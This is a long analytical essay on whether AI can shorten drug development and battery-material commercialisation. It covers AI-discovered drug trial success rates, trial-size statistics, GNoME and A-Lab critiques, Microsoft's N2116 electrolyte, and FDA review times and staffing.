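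It is unclear what to compare the 40 percent with, because ProMarket calls it the industry's ordinary rate, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* puts the industry average at 29 percent. The Phase 1 comparison is weak for a different reason, which is that some of the molecules were existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. Such drugs made up most of the AI pipeline before 2020. They have usually been through safety tests already, so they should do well in Phase 1 whether or not AI picked them.

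The newest first-hand figures come from the research institute of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares AI-enabled drugs from small companies with other drugs from similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the other drugs. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few AI-enabled drugs have finished Phase 3 to compare. IQVIA counted a drug as AI-enabled only if it could verify that AI had played a part, which makes the group more reliable but also small. Success rates across the industry did not change from the year before.

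Another count, presented at a 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered trials in people. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 and only 8 Phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). More than two years earlier, BCG had already counted ten that had completed Phase 2. The two groups presumably disagree about which drugs count as AI-discovered, since the term has no official definition.

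It makes sense that the advantage seen in Phase 1 mostly disappears afterward, given what the companies use AI for. Most of the drugs in IQVIA's group are molecules that AI designed to act on a target biologists already knew. A better-designed molecule is more likely to reach the right tissue and leave other tissues alone, which is mainly what Phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a perfect molecule will fail if the target is wrong. For example, BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 proved safe in 91 adults but missed its goals for both itch and inflammation. AI design doesn't guarantee safety either. Schrödinger, a company whose software simulates the physics of molecules, stopped a cancer drug in Phase 1 in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment.

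### The drugs closest to patients

Rentosertib is the best-known test of AI in drug discovery because Insilico used AI to choose both its target and its structure. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, the company measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Over 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. This is encouraging because existing drugs for the disease only slow the decline. But the company split the patients into four groups, so each average comes from fewer than 20 people.

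Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had treated the first patient in the Phase 3 trial. Every patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year, and the company still has to recruit most of them, so results seem unlikely before 2028.

Generate:Biomedicines has gone faster with GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it engineered with AI. It tested the antibody in 96 people in Phase 1, then went straight to two Phase 3 trials with about 1,600 patients in total. It could skip Phase 2 largely because another company's approved drug already blocks the same protein, so doctors knew the protein matters in asthma.

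By the end of July 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that industry trackers classify as AI-discovered. The drug nearest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has begun a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed is debatable, because Nimbus found it with Schrödinger's software, which combines machine learning with calculations from physics. If the FDA approves it, people who count it as AI-designed may call it the first approved AI drug, but people with a stricter definition will probably wait for rentosertib.

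### What a better success rate saves

*New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, from BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, is the usual source for success rates in trials. From 2011 to 2020, 52.0 percent of drugs that entered Phase 1 went on to Phase 2, 28.9 percent of those to Phase 3, and 57.8 percent of those to an application for approval. Regulators approved 90.6 percent of the applications. Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9 percent, so about 12.7 drugs enter Phase 1 for each one approved.

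The odds may have got worse since. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives an overall success rate of 6.7 percent for 2014 to 2023, or about 15 drugs per approval, but this dataset counts a drug once for every disease a company tests it in. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted each compound once, up to its first approval, and found an average of 14.3 percent, or seven compounds per approval, at 18 large companies.

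The next table starts from the BIO rates and keeps the approval rate at 90.6 percent throughout. For simplicity, it assumes one trial per phase, with 60 people in Phase 1, 200 in Phase 2 and 1,200 in Phase 3.

| Success in Phases 1, 2 and 3 | Phase 1 trials per approval | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials | Participants per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, 29%, 58% (BIO) | 12.7 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4,400 |
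| 75%, 29%, 58% (Phase 1 as in IQVIA's AI group) | 8.8 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4,100 |
| 85%, 40%, 58% (Phases 1 and 2 as in BCG's study) | 5.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 3,600 |
| 85%, 40%, 84% (Phase 3 improves too) | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2,500 |

At the success rates in BCG's study, a company needs to test less than half as many drugs per approval, but needs only 18 percent fewer participants. This is because most participants are in Phase 3, and the number of Phase 3 trials per approval depends only on how often drugs succeed in Phase 3 and are then approved by the regulator. If IQVIA's figures are more accurate, the reduction in participants is only 5 percent. A large reduction would require fewer failures in Phase 3, and nobody yet knows whether AI-discovered drugs fail less often there.

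Better early results can increase the total work. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 15 reach Phase 3 at the BIO rates and 34 at the BCG rates. If companies kept starting 100 drugs a year, at the BCG rates they would need more than twice as many Phase 3 trials and almost twice as many participants, and would get 18 approvals instead of 8. This is probably the best argument that AI will create jobs in clinical trials, but it holds only if somebody pays for the additional Phase 3 trials.

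### Could a trial take one year?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects better drugs to make trials shorter as well as fewer. He speculated in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI models design better drugs. The idea has some logic, because many of today's drugs help only a little or help only some patients, and it takes a long trial to tell a small benefit from chance.

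The median drug's clinical development took 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, puts the length of the trials at about seven years and the cost at more than a billion dollars per drug.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. The chance of success depends on the drug, while the speed depends on how quickly hospitals can recruit patients and how long the drug's effect on the disease takes to appear. Even a drug that is certain to work has to go through the same trial as one that might fail.

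Her main example is osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones that mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it unusually well in rats by removing their ovaries. Results in rats predict so reliably which drugs will work that 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials succeed. But companies must prove that a drug prevents fractures, and few people break a bone in any one year. Trials therefore need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, last three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $50,000 to $60,000 per participant. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

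Osteoporosis already has the kind of reliable drug candidates that AI is supposed to deliver for other diseases, but there have been very few trials because companies won't pay for them. This is a serious problem for both the jobs prediction and Amodei's argument.

**Larger effects need fewer patients.** Teslo's distinction is too sharp, however, because a better drug may also have a larger effect, and a large effect is easier to detect. Statisticians can calculate how much easier. Suppose a fraction p of patients recover on the new drug and a fraction q on the old one. For a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

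n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

patients. The difference between the drugs appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the trial.

Zasocitinib is a good test case because Takeda compared it directly with an older pill, deucravacitinib. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*). With p = 0.365 and q = 0.139, the formula gives 73 patients per group, or 146 in total. If the advantage had been half as large, the trial would have needed 508 patients in total.

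Takeda's Phase 3 trials nevertheless included nearly 3,000 patients, partly to check the drug's safety. If 73 people take a drug, a side effect that affects one person in 100 has a 48 percent chance of not appearing at all. International guidelines generally recommend that about 1,500 people take a drug before it is approved if patients will use it for years to treat a disease that isn't life-threatening. That gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 500. The recommended number doesn't fall when a drug works better, so even an excellent drug for a disease like psoriasis has to be tested in a large group of patients.

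Fractures determine how large an osteoporosis trial must be, so a more effective drug could make the trial much smaller or shorter. Suppose that 1 percent of patients in the comparison group have a relevant fracture each year, or 3 percent over three years. A three-year trial would need about 12,900 patients, which is within Teslo's range, if the drug prevents 30 percent of these fractures, but only 2,700 if it prevents 60 percent. With the more effective drug, the company could instead run a one-year trial with about 8,100 patients, still fewer than companies enrol now. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore possible even in Teslo's example, provided that the drug starts to protect bones almost immediately and not counting the time for recruitment.

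To need a smaller trial, though, the drug would have to be much better, not just more likely to pass. A company that was certain its drug prevented 30 percent of fractures would still need 12,900 patients to prove it. Good existing treatments increase the number of patients needed. If patients in the comparison group take a drug that has already halved their fractures, a new drug that prevents 60 percent of the rest needs about 5,400 patients over three years, twice as many as it would need if they weren't taking that drug.

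Real trials in lung fibrosis show the same trade-off. Boehringer Ingelheim tested nerandomilast in 1,177 patients in 36 countries (AJMC, 2025), and Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant in about 1,255. Both companies divided their patients among two doses and a placebo, so each group had around 400 people. If Insilico divides its 320 patients equally between rentosertib and placebo, each group will have 160. To have the same chance of success, rentosertib would then need an effect about 1.6 times as large as that of a drug tested in groups of 400. Insilico is relying on a strong effect so that it can enroll about 900 fewer patients, but its trial treats them for 52 weeks, as long as the other two.

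Large trials can also give unexpected results. In *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026), admilparant slowed the loss of lung capacity significantly at 60 milligrams twice a day but not at 120. An AI system that had predicted the drug's success might well have recommended the higher dose.

**Measuring something that changes sooner.** Companies can shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a biological sign that predicts how patients will fare. For osteoporosis, the obvious surrogate is bone density. If a drug raises average bone density by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary), a trial with 168 people could detect it. The safety requirement would then determine the number of patients needed, which would be far below 10,000.

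It is hard to show that a surrogate predicts what patients care about. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. In a large trial run later, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Regulators therefore want evidence from many completed trials before they accept a new surrogate. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate. She blames scattered data, a lack of money for work that benefits every company, and a slow regulatory procedure more than scientific difficulty. AI could analyse the pooled data quickly, but companies have to share it first.

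Shorter trials would probably also lead to more trials. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that private companies invested 112 percent more in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogates in about 92 percent of its approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner increases research investment by 7 to 23 percent. Surrogates could therefore reduce the number of trial staff needed per drug but increase the number needed overall.

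**Finding patients and checking data.** Much of the time a drug spends in development has little to do with biology. Insilico first gave rentosertib to a volunteer in late 2021 and treated the first Phase 3 patient almost five years later. The Phase 2 trial in between treated each patient for only 12 weeks. The rest of the time went on recruiting patients, analysing data, planning, raising money and getting permission. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that, across the industry, the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months in the latest annual figures. A year earlier, the institute called recruitment the biggest opportunity to speed up trials.

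AI can help with much of this by searching medical records for suitable patients, choosing hospitals that are likely to find them, drafting applications and looking for errors in the data. Teslo agrees that such tools help "at the margins", but doubts that they will shorten trials much without changes to the rules. IQVIA's figures give her some support, since drug development slowed in 2025 even though companies already had many of these tools. The figures are weaker evidence about the AI systems of late 2026, because most of the drugs they cover went through trials before those systems existed.

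Another reason Teslo expects trials to remain important is that AI models for drug discovery learn mostly from experiments on cells and animals, which are poor guides to what happens in people. To predict success in patients much better, the models would need far more human data, which has to come from early trials. She would like companies to run more small trials to collect this data, measuring many things in each patient. Those trials would need research nurses and physicians even if the drugs failed. Better AI could therefore increase the demand for trial staff until the models have learned enough to make some trials unnecessary.

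Automating the paperwork would save much more labour than recruiting patients faster. In the estimate for rentosertib, the monitors and the central team account for 40 of the 62 person-years, and they do most of their work on a computer. If AI halved that work, the trial would need 42 person-years. However quickly the 320 patients were recruited, they would still make 3,840 visits, and nurses would still have to measure their breathing.

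## Turning a new battery material into a safe product

A new battery material needs years of testing, and then a factory, before it can go into a car, although it doesn't go through clinical trials. The table lists the stages for a new powder for the positive electrode of a car battery. The times and costs are rough estimates, and some stages overlap.

| Stage | Usual time | Rough cost | Main specialists |
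|---|---|---|---|
| Making the compound | Days to months | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Solid-state chemists, crystallographers |
| First test cells | Weeks to months | Tens of thousands | Electrochemists, laboratory technicians |
| Cycle-life and storage tests | Three months to two years | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Battery test engineers, data analysts |
| Larger cells | One to two years | Millions | Cell designers, electrochemists |
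| Pilot production | One to three years | Tens of millions or more | Process and equipment engineers |
| Samples for customers | Two to four years | Tens of millions | Cell designers, carmakers' test engineers |
| Abuse and transport tests | Weeks to months for each design | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Safety-test engineers, fire specialists |
| Factory | Two to four years to build and bring up to speed | Hundreds of millions to billions | Process and quality engineers, plant operators |

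### From a few grams to a car

A chemist grinds the ingredients together, heats them for hours and identifies what has formed using X-rays, which each crystal structure scatters in its own pattern. The first attempt often gives a mixture of compounds, so the chemist changes the recipe and tries again. Once the powder is pure enough, a technician spreads it on metal foil and seals it into a cell the size of a coin.

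A laboratory coin cell stores perhaps 0.015 watt-hours, and a car's battery stores about five million times as much. For its size, the coin cell also contains far more liquid electrolyte than would be practical in a commercial cell, and the excess can hide reactions that slowly use the liquid up. Larger cells reveal these reactions, along with swelling and overheating.

A material can be excellent in one respect and still be unusable. Physics Magazine describes a compound for flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. AI predicted that the compound would be very stable, and in the laboratory it lasted 1,000 times longer than earlier organic candidates. But it didn't dissolve well enough, so the researchers had to go back and work on its solubility.

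Cycle-life tests take a fixed amount of time, whoever runs them. Suppose a carmaker wants cells that keep 80 percent of their capacity after 1,000 full charges. If each charge and each discharge takes three hours, the test lasts 6,000 hours, or 250 days. A machine does nearly all the work. Charging faster would shorten the test, but it wears cells out in different ways.

Cells also age while a car is parked. Many carmakers guarantee their batteries for eight years, so engineers speed up the ageing by storing cells in ovens. As a rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every rise of 10 degrees Celsius, so two years at 45 degrees can stand in for eight years at 25. Engineers can't go much hotter, because higher temperatures also start reactions that would never happen in a parked car.

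Carmakers usually want several rounds of samples. Engineers may build the first ones, called A-samples, largely by hand. B-samples have nearly the final design and come from a pilot line, and C-samples come from the machines that will make the product. The carmaker tests each round, repeating months of charging and discharging. QuantumScape, a company founded in 2010 to develop solid-state batteries, sent carmakers its first A-samples in late 2022 and its first B-samples in late 2024.

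The United Nations transport tests for lithium cells, known as UN 38.3, simulate the low pressure in an aircraft, heat and cold, vibration, shocks, short circuits, crushing, overcharging and forced discharge. In the temperature test, a cell that weighs more than 500 grams goes through ten cycles of 12 hours at 72°C and 12 hours at −40°C. This takes ten days, however many staff the laboratory has.

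Carmakers also test whole battery packs. Engineers force one cell into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it, and check whether the runaway spreads to other cells. Under a Chinese standard that took effect for new models in July 2026, the pack must not catch fire or explode. If it does, engineers have to change the design and repeat many of the earlier tests.

Factories then have to make the same safe cell millions of times. A pack may contain 4,000 small cells, so if one cell in a million has a dangerous flaw, one car in 250 carries such a cell. A plant that makes enough cells for half a million cars a year might employ around 2,000 people, most of them operators and maintenance technicians. But if a new electrode powder works on existing machines, the plant may need only a few more engineers during the changeover.

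### GNoME's predicted crystals

So far, AI has helped most with the search for new materials, which comes before all these stages. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced that Google DeepMind's GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. GNoME makes variations on known crystals, for example by swapping one element for another, and a neural network estimates their energy. Slower calculations based on quantum mechanics check the promising ones, and the network learns from the results.

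"Stable" here means only that a compound can't lower its energy by splitting into other known compounds. Suppose elements A and B form two known compounds, A₃B with an energy of −0.40 electronvolts per atom and AB₃ with −0.50. A mixture with equal numbers of atoms from each contains as much A as B and has an average energy of −0.45. A predicted compound AB therefore counts as stable if its energy is below −0.45. The calculation doesn't show how to make AB or whether it would be useful.

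It also assumes a temperature of absolute zero and puts every atom in its own fixed place, but similar atoms tend to mix at random in a hot furnace. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, describe a GNoME crystal in which terbium and samarium, two very similar metals, occupy separate positions. They consider this highly unlikely, because a real sample would almost certainly be a disordered version of a structure that chemists already know.

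Cheetham and Seshadri looked at the first 250 entries in one GNoME archive and at ten random entries from the full list of stable structures. All ten had known relatives. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once, though their sample was small. By their count, about 11 percent of the full list, or more than 40,000 entries, contains highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which rules out almost any ordinary use.

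According to Google DeepMind, outside laboratories had made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted. This is good evidence that GNoME can predict real compounds, but the laboratories weren't following its predictions. The figure also doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the other crystals.

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested predictions from three large public databases, though not GNoME's own list. They tried to make 34 compounds that the databases list as stable or nearly so, using an electric arc to melt metals and other elements together. Only three formed a predicted structure and were also new to science. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted one. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and most of the rest separated into other compounds.

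Most battery materials are oxides, sulphides or chlorides, which need other methods, so the result is only a rough guide to them. Other groups' results vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made none of the 15 predicted sulphides and selenides it attempted, and another that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds. The successful team worked within a family of compounds that chemists already understood well, which may explain the difference.

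Better software could prevent some of the failures. A separate model estimates from the formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. It put the chance of disorder above 50 percent for at least 11 of the 34 compounds, and none of those formed the predicted structure. For all three new compounds, the estimate was 20 percent or less. Using this filter, chemists would have made the same discoveries with much less furnace work, although many compounds with low estimates failed too.

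Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used software to choose compounds that a laboratory could probably make. They made 7 of 16 in three days. Six of the seven were already in the literature, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, so the software was better at finding compounds that could be made than at finding new ones.

No battery on sale in late 2026 is publicly known to use a crystal first predicted by GNoME. Few of the crystals it predicted have even reached a laboratory test. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that hardly any computed solid electrolytes, the materials that could replace the flammable liquid in today's batteries, have been validated experimentally at any scale.

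### The A-Lab and its critics

At the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray patterns, while software checks whether each attempt worked and adjusts the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

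Seven chemists in Princeton and London rechecked the X-ray patterns of 43 A-Lab products, two of which the lab had made with human help. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none of the products was new. They thought two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

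The main fault was in how the software interpreted the patterns. It adjusted a model of the predicted crystal until the calculated pattern resembled the measured one. But a known disordered compound, or a mixture of known compounds, can produce a very similar pattern. The software checked for evidence of the predicted crystal but did not properly test these more ordinary explanations.

The A-Lab team checked the X-ray patterns by hand and published an *Author Correction*. The correction removes one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four whose X-ray results were inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets. The team also explains that "new" had meant new to its prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

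The critics were largely right about novelty. The two sides still disagree about how many compounds the software identified correctly, partly because the A-Lab team accepts some partly disordered versions of a target, while Leeman and colleagues regard a disordered compound as a different material from the ordered one. None of the 36 compounds appears to have reached a product by late 2026, though the A-Lab team aimed to show that robots could make predicted compounds, not to develop one for sale.

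The dispute is good evidence that robot laboratories need experienced crystallographers, but not that they need many. Leeman and six colleagues, who presumably had other work to do, published a detailed review of all 43 products within about three months. They also want more reliable software for reading the patterns, which would reduce the work further.

### N2116, the battery that ran a clock

Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, went further and built a working battery with an AI-selected material. They were looking for a solid electrolyte, which has to let lithium ions through but block electrons. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the search.

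The team generated 32.6 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. AI models predicted that 589,609 would be stable, and further filters for electrical and chemical properties reduced these to 583. Simulations of how fast lithium moves through the materials cut the list to 147. After removing materials that were too expensive, stiff or dense, the team had 23, of which 18 had compositions nobody had reported. All of this took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines.

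PNNL's chemists then picked four materials and ground the ingredients by hand with a mortar and pestle. Three attempts produced only a known compound. The fourth produced Na₂LiYCl₆, which is apparently the material that Microsoft and PNNL call N2116, after the proportions in its formula.

The simulations had predicted that Na₂LiYCl₆ would have a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature. Batteries usually need about 1. The chemists measured 0.0022 at 100 degrees, where ions move much more easily. Extrapolating their measurements to room temperature gives a value several thousand times lower than the prediction. Related compounds with more lithium conducted better but saved less lithium.

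The lithium saving was a large part of the material's appeal. Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024) suggested that the material might reduce a battery's need for lithium by roughly 70 percent. That figure roughly matches the material's formula, in which sodium replaces two of every three lithium atoms, but the formula covers only the electrolyte, and a lithium battery's electrodes contain lithium too.

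Fast Company saw the prototypes, coin-sized batteries that powered a digital clock and some LED lights. This was an easy test, because a clock needs very little current. PNNL (2024) said that the compound needed more work to match published benchmarks. It also said that getting from the list of candidates to a working battery had taken less than nine months. Vijay Murugesan, who led the laboratory work, says in Freethink's *Microsoft AI discovers 18 new battery materials in two weeks* that he used to spend two years testing a single idea. But the laboratory work still took about 80 times as long as the computing.

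N2116 doesn't seem to have reached any product by late 2026. PNNL has licensed one of its solid-state battery materials to the company Ampcera, which will develop it. *PNNL and Ampcera to Commercialize All-Solid-State Battery Materials* (Risenmay and Brettman, 2025), which announced the plan, doesn't identify the material as N2116.

The search may also have discarded better materials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would have rejected most known electrolytes, including two of the best studied. Their AI models had also learned only from perfectly ordered crystals, although lithium often moves fastest through disordered ones. Somebody who knew the field had to notice these limits, and finding out how much they mattered will take more laboratory work.

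### How lithium-ion batteries reached the shops

The lithium-ion battery took about 15 years to get from the laboratory to a product. In the mid-1970s Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, built a rechargeable battery with one electrode of titanium disulphide and the other of lithium metal. Recharging made the lithium grow needles that could pierce the separator and start a fire. The delay was partly scientific, because nobody had a safe replacement for the lithium metal, and partly commercial, because Exxon lost interest in the early 1980s.

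In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found that lithium cobalt oxide made a much better positive electrode, giving about 4 volts. The university chose not to patent it, and Western battery makers showed little interest. This was partly a commercial failure, but the battery also still lacked a suitable negative electrode. By 1985 Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, had made one from a form of carbon that could take up lithium ions. When he dropped an iron weight on test cells, those with lithium metal burst into flames, but his carbon cells did not.

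The six-year delay after 1985 was mostly due to manufacturing. Manufacturers had to coat long strips of foil evenly, keep moisture out and make every cell alike. Sony had an advantage because it already made magnetic tape, which also involves spreading a thin layer of powder on a long strip. It also had a reason to hurry, because its video cameras needed lighter batteries. Sony put the first lithium-ion batteries on sale in 1991.

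Today's AI might have shortened the nine years between Whittingham's battery and Yoshino's, perhaps by suggesting cobalt oxide and carbon together. It would have had less effect on the six years that followed. Sony needed only small batteries for expensive gadgets, and lithium-ion cars didn't go on sale in any numbers until nearly two decades later.

### What could go faster

Krause, the head of Radical AI, takes his figures of ten years and $100 million from IBM Research, which also has an interest because it develops AI for finding materials. IBM's figures are for discovering a material, but Krause applies the ten years to everything up to the factory floor. Gerbrand Ceder of the University of California, Berkeley, is also Radical AI's chief science officer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Materials Science*, he cites an old study, which he doesn't name, that found an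 average of 18 years from concept to market.

Innovation News Network's *Accelerating materials innovation with AI* gives 10 to 20 years from concept to product and attributes this to a report by the US National Academies, which has no such interest. The estimate of a decade is therefore believable, and may be too short for the whole process. The $100 million figure has no comparable support.

Robots should make the early stages much faster. Krause says his company's laboratory found 300 alloys in 16 weeks, while researchers everywhere reported 3,493 alloys of the same general type in 22 years. If the two counts are comparable, one laboratory worked about six times as fast as the whole field. Battery materials have been harder because many react with air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an A-Lab that makes lithium compounds inside a sealed glovebox because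 they would spoil outside it. People still do part of the measuring. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) reports that high temperatures and recipes with many steps are also difficult for robots.

Software can shorten cycle-life tests by predicting how long a cell will last from its first charges. This is difficult because a cell that keeps 80 percent of its capacity after 1,000 cycles loses only about 0.02 percent per cycle on average, and many cells hardly fade at all until they suddenly decline. The models therefore look for small changes in the shape of the voltage curve. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used such predictions to compare 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days, and estimated that testing them all to the end would have taken more than 500 days.

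Those cells were a commercial type with a well-known chemistry. A new material might fail in a way that doesn't appear in the model's training data, so a carmaker would still want to run the full test on the final design. Early prediction is most useful for dropping poor candidates sooner. It saves more machine time than labour, since the machines already run with little supervision.

Simulation could help with manufacturing too. Engineers can model how the wet electrode coating spreads and dries, and how rollers compress it, before using material on a real production line. But the model needs accurate measurements of the new powder, and Ceder says that people often don't understand which imperfections matter until they start making a material in bulk. He and his colleague Kristin Persson also point out that researchers rarely publish their failures, so AI has few to learn from. Robot laboratories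 record everything, which should gradually fix this.

An invented schedule illustrates how much time all this could save. Suppose finding and making a material takes three years, testing it in small and larger cells takes two, pilot production and samples take four, and building a factory takes three, for a total of 12 years. If AI and robots cut the first stage to three months and early prediction halves the second, the total falls to just over eight years. To reach six, the last two stages would have to shrink from a combined seven years to less than five.

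AI would mostly save the labour of chemists and technicians who look for materials and test small cells. Process engineers and plant operators would have as much work per product as before, and there could be more products. Ceder argues that nobody wants to invest in materials because they take so long, and Persson says that venture capitalists prefer software, which can make money in two years. Eight years is still long by comparison, but if an eight-year project attracts investors who would have refused a twelve-year one, companies will build more pilot lines and need more engineers to run them.

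## Getting approval from a regulator

A new battery material has to satisfy test houses and a carmaker, but nobody in the United States may sell the kidney pill until the FDA approves it. The company applies after the last large trial, when it has spent most of the development money.

### What the company sends, and who reads it

The application follows an international format with five parts. The first contains forms and the proposed label, the text doctors read to learn what the drug is for and how to use it. The second summarises the rest. The third describes how the company makes the pill and tests each batch, the fourth reports the animal studies, and the fifth reports the trials in people. The company also sends a data file with every patient's measurements, so that the agency's statisticians can redo the main calculations. The application can run to hundreds of thousands of pages.

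Each member of the review team reads the part that matches their training, and much of the work is asking questions. Suppose the statistician finds that the pill looks effective only if the analysis leaves out patients who dropped out. The team asks the company why those patients left, the company sends more analyses, and the physician has to judge whether the benefit is real.

FDA staff first have 60 days to check that the application is complete. The agency then has ten months to decide, or six for a priority review, so the whole process takes about twelve or eight months. In 2023 the agency met at least 97 percent of its review goals for 11 of 12 types of submission, according to FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025). If the FDA refuses approval, it sends the company a letter listing the faults, and once the company has fixed them, the FDA takes another two to six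 months.

Meanwhile, inspectors may visit the factory to see whether it can make the drug as the application describes, and whether its laboratory records are genuine. They can skip a factory that colleagues have inspected recently. AI plays only a small part in this so far. According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), the FDA has used AI since May to pick low-risk factories for a trial of one-day inspections, but an agency official described inspections run entirely by AI as theoretical.

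After approval, the company still has to report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, send regular safety summaries, and ask permission before making major changes to the manufacturing process. Even trials with 1,500 patients would probably not reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

In the European Union, specialists from national agencies do most of the reviewing. They have 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and the European Commission then makes the legal decision. Britain's regulator can rely on an approval by the FDA or the European Union and decide in as few as 60 days. Britain then needs fewer reviewers, but it may repeat another agency's mistake.

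### How much time a faster review could save

IQVIA's median for clinical development was ten years. The calculation below uses that as the time from the first dose in a person to approval, including a twelve-month review. It adds an assumed four years of earlier laboratory and animal work, for a total of 14 years, or 168 months.

| Change | Months saved | Share of the 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Priority instead of standard review | 4 | 2% |
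| Review in two months | 10 | 6% |
| No review at all | 12 | 7% |
| Trials, and the gaps between them, a quarter shorter | 27 | 16% |

Even abolishing the review would save less than half as much time as shortening the trials by a quarter. The review would matter more if everything else sped up. If the kidney pill took only four years from start to finish, a twelve-month review would be a quarter of the total.

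These months matter to companies out of proportion to their length, because the patent is running out and the drug could already be earning money. For a drug that will sell $1 billion a year, ten months of sales are worth more than $800 million. The FDA also affects development well before the final year, because it advises companies on which trials to run. Bad or late advice could delay a company more than a slow review.

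### The staff cuts of 2025

The FDA's drug centre handles most medicines, and its biologics centre handles vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. The table uses headcounts from the FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation*.

| | October 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug centre | 6,044 | 4,888 | −19% |
| Biologics centre | 1,373 | 1,122 | −18% |

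Only some of these people read applications for new drugs, while others work on generic drugs, safety monitoring or enforcement. The drug centre hired 546 people from outside in the year to September 2024. The following year it hired 126, 102 of them in the first three months, before the change of government had any effect.

In most recent years the agency has received between 100 and 150 full applications for new drugs and biological products, and thousands of requests to change existing ones. It approves around 50 entirely new drugs a year. Review times held steady in 2025 even though the agency lost almost a fifth of its staff, according to an Endpoints News analysis cited in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. If each application needed a fixed number of staff, that loss should have caused a visible backlog. In July 2026 a venture capital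 group told Reuters that the pace of approvals had held so far (Beasley, *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics*).

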